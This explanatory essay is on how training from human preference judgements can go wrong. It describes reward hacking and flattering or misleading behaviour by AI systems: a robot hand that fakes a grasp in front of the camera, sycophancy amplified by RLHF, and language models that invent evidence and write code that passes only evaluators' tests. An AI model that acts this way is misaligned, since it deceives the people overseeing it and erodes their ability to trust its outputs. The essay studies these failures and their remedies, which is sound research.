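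Experts presumably notice more than newcomers, but there is little evidence for relying on them. The judges in the *S-EPOA* test knew the tasks well and still made more errors when the pairs were close. A gymnastics coach might see things in a human backflip that other people miss, but it is less clear who would count as an expert on a one-legged robot.

Asking about each quality separately is promising when a comparison involves a trade-off. Suppose the left flip is better by 2 points for height but worse by 1.8 points for its landing. It is better by only 0.2 overall, so an answer about which flip is better carries about 0.006 bits. If the judge instead says which flip is higher and which landing is steadier, the two answers together carry about 0.7 bits, because the judge can easily tell the clips apart and only has difficulty adding up the differences.

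This may be why separate criteria worked for Torne and colleagues, who used them for handling toast and tableware. Someone still has to decide how much extra height justifies a shakier landing, but only once for all the clips. Separate criteria don't help anyone choose between two flips that look identical.

### Differences that nobody can see

If the only goal is for a backflip to look good to people, two flips that nobody can tell apart are equally good, so there is no error to correct. A difference people can't see matters when the robot also has to meet some other standard.

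Joint wear is one example. An agent might run a motor at full force while rapidly reversing its direction. Each push lasts a few thousandths of a second, so the joint barely moves and the flip looks normal. This doesn't damage the simulated Hopper, but it would heat a physical robot's motors and wear its gears.

Removing the standard penalty for large torques, as the 2017 researchers did, was reasonable for testing how well an agent learns from human preferences, but it left nothing to discourage this behaviour. The reward model does receive the torques as input. But if the judge's answers have no connection with them, it has no basis for scoring them correctly. The simple solution is to add a written penalty to the learned reward:

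r̂ − c(τ₁² + τ₂² + τ₃²)

Here τ₁, τ₂ and τ₃ are the three torques, and c sets how much they matter. People can then judge the flip, while a formula accounts for the torques.

A small risk of falling is hard to judge because falls, though easy to see, rarely appear in the clips. Suppose one policy falls on 1 flip in 100 and another on 1 in 1,000. If each comparison shows a judge one flip from each policy, about 99 percent of comparisons will contain no fall, so the policies will usually look equally safe.

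The reward model can still help. Judges will have seen many falls early in training and marked them down, so the model should give similar falls a low score during practice, even when no person sees them. At one flip every four seconds, 70 hours of practice contain 63,000 flips. The riskier policy would fall about 630 times and the safer one about 63 times, so the agent has many chances to learn the difference.

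A program can count the final policy's falls by measuring the height of the robot's torso, so this check needs no human judgement. If the robot completes 300 flips without falling, we can be about 95 percent confident that it falls on fewer than 1 flip in 100. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flips without a fall, or a little over three hours of simulated time.

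## When bad behaviour looks good to the judge

When two backflips are nearly identical, a judge's mistakes sometimes favour one and sometimes the other, so they cancel out over enough answers. Mistakes do more damage when they mostly favour the same behaviour. If people tend to prefer the worse of two behaviours, every extra answer reinforces the error in the reward model, and the agent gets better at the worse behaviour as it trains.

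### Random error and consistent error

Suppose that the two clips in each pair differ only in that the robot has some flaw in one of them. One judge is careless and picks the flawless clip only 60 percent of the time. Another picks the flawed clip 60 percent of the time, perhaps because the flaw makes the movement look more energetic. The table shows the chance that most of a judge's answers favour the flawless clip.

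| Number of answers | Careless judge | Judge who leans towards the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The two judges are about equally good after one answer, but after a hundred answers the first has almost certainly taught the right lesson and the second the wrong one.

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to the second judge's answers gives the flawed clip a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The usual 10 percent allowance for random answers raises the lead to 0.45, because it treats some of the judge's correct choices as slips. Testing the reward model on held-back answers does not expose the problem, because those answers have the same bias. Extra judges help only if they don't share that bias.

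A lead of 0.41 points sounds harmless, but training can magnify it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's false belief. They assume the common penalty of strength λ for moving away from the starting policy π₀. In theory, the best policy under that penalty is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r̂(y)/λ) / Z

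where y is a behaviour, r̂(y) is its predicted reward, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. If the flaw is the only thing that affects the reward, training multiplies the odds of flawed behaviour by exp(0.41/λ).

| Penalty strength λ | Share of flawed behaviour, starting at 50% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 46% |
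| 0.1 | 98% | 87% |

If the penalty is weak enough, answers that favour the flaw 60 percent of the time therefore lead the trained policy to produce it nearly every time. The backflipping Hopper had no penalty of this kind. The formula also shows when the flaw stays rare, since training cannot multiply a behaviour that the starting policy never produces.

A majority in favour of the flaw is not always enough to cause this, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences. Shapira and colleagues show that, under weak training, whether the reward model favours the flawed behaviour depends on the average of log(p/(1 − p)) over pairs, where p is the chance that the judge picks that behaviour. Suppose p is 0.6 in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth the flaw is so obvious that p is 0.01. The flawed behaviour still wins 54 percent of all comparisons, but the average is about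 −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours the flawless behaviour.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the responses that agreed scored higher on average. When the researchers then generated several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Because the experiment tested reward models and not people, it doesn't show how much of the bias came from the human judges and how much from reward models that generalised badly from sound judgements.

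In the simple example, the smallest correction would subtract 0.41 points from any flawed behaviour. But that requires a program that can recognise the flaw, and Shapira and colleagues have not tested the correction in training.

### The hand that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI's post about the 2017 work includes a short animation of a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, the robot put its hand between the object and the camera. From the camera's position it seemed to be grasping the object, so people approved.

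The agent did not need any concept of a camera or a viewer to learn this. A real grasp takes precise finger movements, while placing the hand between the camera and the object takes hardly any, so an agent moving at random will find the apparent grasp far sooner. Once judges preferred a few such clips, ordinary training made the behaviour more common.

This is reward hacking, but it wasn't caused by the kind of reward model flaw that fresh comparisons can correct. The reward model accurately predicted the judges' choices, so asking them about more clips of the same kind would have confirmed the mistake.

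To fix this, the researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for the judges to estimate depth and see that the hand was not where it appeared to be. OpenAI gives no figures for how well the agent grasped afterwards. A second camera would presumably have worked too, but someone first had to notice that the grasp was fake. Any answers collected before the fix still favour the fake grasp until the researchers delete them or outnumber them with new ones.

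The torques in a robot's joints are even harder to show than depth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* therefore dropped the torque penalties, and also left them out of the true reward used to grade the finished agents. This was fair to the judges, but an agent that wasted effort in every joint would have lost no points, so the published results don't measure how the judges' inability to see torques affected the agents.

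The judges' answers may even have encouraged large torques. If people like high flips, and high flips take strong pushes, then large torques will appear mostly in the preferred clips. The reward model receives the torques as input, so it could learn to reward large ones. A written penalty would then have to cancel that learned reward before it could discourage them.

### What follows from a partial view

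*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general case in which judges see only part of what the agent does. The true total reward of an attempt is G. A judge who cannot tell which of several events produced a video averages G over them, weighting each event by how likely it seems. This average is the apparent reward, G_obs. The judge compares attempts by G_obs, but the standard method assumes that the judge saw everything. Given unlimited answers, the method therefore learns G_obs instead of G and trains the agent to look as good as possible.

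Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real grasp by the robot hand is worth 1 and a fake one 0, and that the two look identical on video. Judges who see an apparent grasp think there is an 80 percent chance that it is real. An agent that tries to grasp the object succeeds 60 percent of the time and visibly drops it otherwise, while an agent that fakes the grasp always appears to succeed.

| Policy | True reward | Apparent reward | Overestimate | Underestimate |
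|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to grasp | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Fakes it | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Training on the judges' answers teaches the robot to fake the grasp. More suspicious judges would not prevent this. If they thought the grasp was real only 30 percent of the time, the apparent reward would fall to 0.18 for real grasping and 0.30 for faking, so faking would still score higher. As long as the two pictures are identical, suspicion lowers both scores by the same proportion. The white lines worked because they made the pictures different.

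Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes the judge overestimate it more than a reference policy does, and so earns a higher apparent reward. In overjustification, the policy reduces the judge's underestimates at the expense of the true reward. They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to plan the next step.

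Their main theorem compares a policy that looks best with one that really is best, where neither is best in both respects. It holds when the same events always produce the same video. The best-looking policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. Write J for a policy's average true reward, J_obs for its average apparent reward, and E⁺ and E⁻ for the average overestimate and underestimate. For any policy,

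J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so the left-hand side is larger for it. The right-hand side must be larger too, so E⁺ is higher or E⁻ is lower. A higher E⁺ with a higher apparent reward is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ with a lower true reward is overjustification.

The theorem does not establish how often the two policies differ. The whole movement of a backflip is visible from the side, so the best-looking flip may well be the best one, leaving aside the torques.

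A program could also try to allow for what the judge cannot see. Lang and colleagues prove that this sometimes recovers the true reward, but that in other cases even unlimited answers and perfect knowledge of the judge's beliefs are not enough. In the grasping example, the program can learn from the answers only that the picture is worth 0.8 to the judge. That value fits a reward of 1 for a real grasp and 0 for a fake, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. It also fits a reward of 0 for a real grasp and 4 for a fake, since 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The program cannot tell from the answers which reward is right, and an agent trained on the second would fake every grasp.

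In four small tests with a scripted judge and an agent that installs software, the corrected method found the best policy three times and the standard method never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. They also admit that the method requires knowing what each judge believes, which differs from person to person.

### People who judge language models

The method later spread from robots to language models, where a judge compares two written answers instead of two clips. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train models to summarise articles. The models mostly learned to copy whole sentences, and judges rated the results highly, possibly because they took copying as an easy sign of accuracy. In 2022 OpenAI used the method to train InstructGPT, a general language model, to follow instructions, and developers have since used variants of it to train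 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Researchers have measured the limits of human judges best with language models, because they can give people questions with known answers and count the mistakes.

The best-known measurement comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They asked whether training on human approval makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch, even when nobody intends it to. They spent 150 hours of human time on two tasks:

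- In reading comprehension, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had the passage and three minutes.
- In programming, the model wrote a short program. The judges were 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in the language Python. They had ten minutes, and could run the program on test cases of their own.

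Judges saw 250 questions per task, with answers from the model before and after training, and did not know which was which. They earned more money for correct verdicts. An answer counted as approved if the judge was more than 50 percent confident in it.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model learned from people's verdicts on this kind of question, and the other from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they used a script instead. It gave a point to any program that passed the two simplest tests, because the judges in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The script's verdicts matched the judges' verdicts almost as well as the judges' verdicts matched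 each other.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on the task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, script | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more often correct, but people approved of them more often. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the result can't be explained by training leaving only harder mistakes behind. Random error on a yes-or-no question can push a judge's error rate towards 50 percent but not past it, so with an error rate of 58.5 percent, the arguments must have been misleading people.

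The judges worked diligently. They used the full three minutes for both reading models and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the untrained one (558 seconds against 540). The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the simple tests people tend to write. In one case, its program passed every test the judge tried but only 26.8 percent of the official ones. The untrained model's program failed the judge's first test but passed 58.3 percent of the official ones.

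Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models did become more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than training itself, caused the misleading behaviour.

### A dispute over the evidence

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. But they argue that this experiment did not test normal training, because they found in its code that the reward models for the reading task never saw the story. The models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so they could not reward correctness, only arguments that sounded right.

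The reading model also received too little text. The program cut each story off so early that, in about 86 to 88 percent of cases, what remained did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to give the same answer, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. The program also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

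They then reran the version with general preferences. They gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the new model but left out part of the story again, accuracy barely improved.

Wen's group replied in the LessWrong forum's version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*. They say cutting texts short is common in popular training software. They withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended.

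The critique is right that the original paper should have mentioned this, since it presented its training as standard practice. A company would treat training a reading model without the text as a bug, so the numbers in the table are a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people. But Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people accepted far more wrong answers from these models still stands.

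The two experiments fit the theory of Lang and colleagues quite well. The reward produced persuasion when it could not depend on the story and accuracy when it could. Real judges usually fall between these two cases, because they have the document but not the time to read it properly. Neither experiment trained a model on such judges' answers.

### Helping the judge

Another program might point out what human judges miss. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, people train helper programs on tasks they can judge easily, then judge a harder task with the helpers' assistance. The proposal's example is a program that writes fantasy novels, which take a long time to read. One helper could summarise the plot and another could check the grammar. People can train the first helper by comparing many summaries of short stories, without reading any novels. Once trained,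 the novel-writing program could help people judge something harder still. The scheme depends on each helper's job being easier to judge than the task it helps with. A helper's consistent errors also pass to everything trained with its help.

In the simplest version, a single helper writes criticisms. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model on people's criticisms of short summaries. People from the same pool of workers then looked for faults in summaries of longer texts, either alone or with eight of the model's criticisms. With the criticisms, they found about 50 percent more faults in roughly the same time.

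Some of the extra faults could have been false alarms, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries with a deliberate flaw. Unassisted judges found the flaw 27 percent of the time and assisted judges 45 percent, each give or take 5 points, so judges missed more than half of the flaws even with help. About 71 percent of assisted criticisms were valid, against 73 percent of unassisted ones, so assistance did not make people noticeably more gullible.

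In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used human comparisons to train a model to criticise computer code. For naturally occurring bugs, people preferred the model's criticisms to those written by people 63 percent of the time. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it made fewer of these false reports than the model did alone, and caught a similar number of real bugs.

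Training a critic on human preferences also brings back the original problem, since the critic can earn reward for criticisms that merely sound convincing. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to address this. Two agents argue for different answers, a person picks the winner, and training rewards that agent. Each agent then gains by exposing the other's false claims, and the judge only has to settle the point they disagree on.

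Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), on the same collection of stories that Wen's group used. The debaters could read the full story, but the judges saw only quotations from it. Human judges reached the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without one. That is a much larger gain than Saunders and colleagues measured, but part of it comes from the judges knowing nothing of the text at the start.

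Wen and colleagues point out that most research on assisting human judges does not test the assistance on subtle errors that mislead people. They name the work by Saunders's group as an exception. It would be useful to give the judges in Wen's study a critic or a second debater and see how many wrong answers they still accept.

### Is checking easier than doing?

People who expect assisted judges to keep up with better agents rely on the idea that checking a result is easier than producing it. In one of the test tasks that Saunders and colleagues used, for example, the model has to set each of nine variables to true or false so that a list of short conditions all hold. There are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations, but a person can check a proposed answer by reading down the list, and a critic only needs to name one condition that fails. Adding a variable doubles the number of combinations but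 hardly increases the time needed to check an answer.

Saunders and colleagues also found some evidence that models can keep giving human judges useful help as their outputs become harder to judge. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. They warn that this trend may not be fundamental and might disappear if models were trained with reinforcement learning to write both the summaries and the criticisms.

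The opposing argument comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Ajeya Cotra, Mark Xu and Paul Christiano, who was also lead author on the 2017 backflip paper. They imagine a machine that guards a diamond in a vault. One network predicts what the security camera will show after any series of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted video looks best. In some cases, a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The network accurately predicts what the camera will show, and people approve the actions because the diamond appears to be safe. Watching more carefully would not help, because the video contains no evidence of the theft.

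To predict the video correctly, the network may well have to represent the theft somewhere in its calculations. Researchers could train a second network to answer "Is the diamond still there?" from those calculations, but people can supply correct training answers only in cases they understand. Two very different networks would fit all those answers. One outputs what the calculations imply about the diamond, and the other outputs what a person would conclude from the video. They disagree only when the video is misleading, which is when people need the first one. Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024.

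Saunders and colleagues measured a small version of this problem by comparing how well their models could detect that a summary was flawed with how well they could describe the flaw. The models were worse at describing flaws, and there was no clear sign that larger models closed the gap. A critic may therefore detect a flaw without showing it to the judge.

The evidence that checking is easier comes mostly from tasks where the judge could in principle find everything on the page, such as the nine variables or the text behind a summary. A critic or debater saves the judge from searching, which is valuable as tasks get longer. The diamond is different because a helper can say that the picture is fake, but the judge can't confirm this from the video. The white lines solved the problem with the grasping hand because they added evidence to the scene.

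Inspecting a few attempts thoroughly takes less work than improving every video. Lang and colleagues mention research on combining judgements based on full information, which take more effort, with easier ones based on a partial view. Thorough inspection is easy in a simulator, because a program can lift the hand and check whether the object comes with it. If one attempt in twenty gets this test and a fake grasp loses 20 points when caught, faking loses an average of 1 point per attempt, more than the 0.8 it earned from the judges in the earlier example. To check on the diamond, somebody would have to open the vault. The report's main concern was future systems whose actions nobody could inspect thoroughly, however much effort they made.
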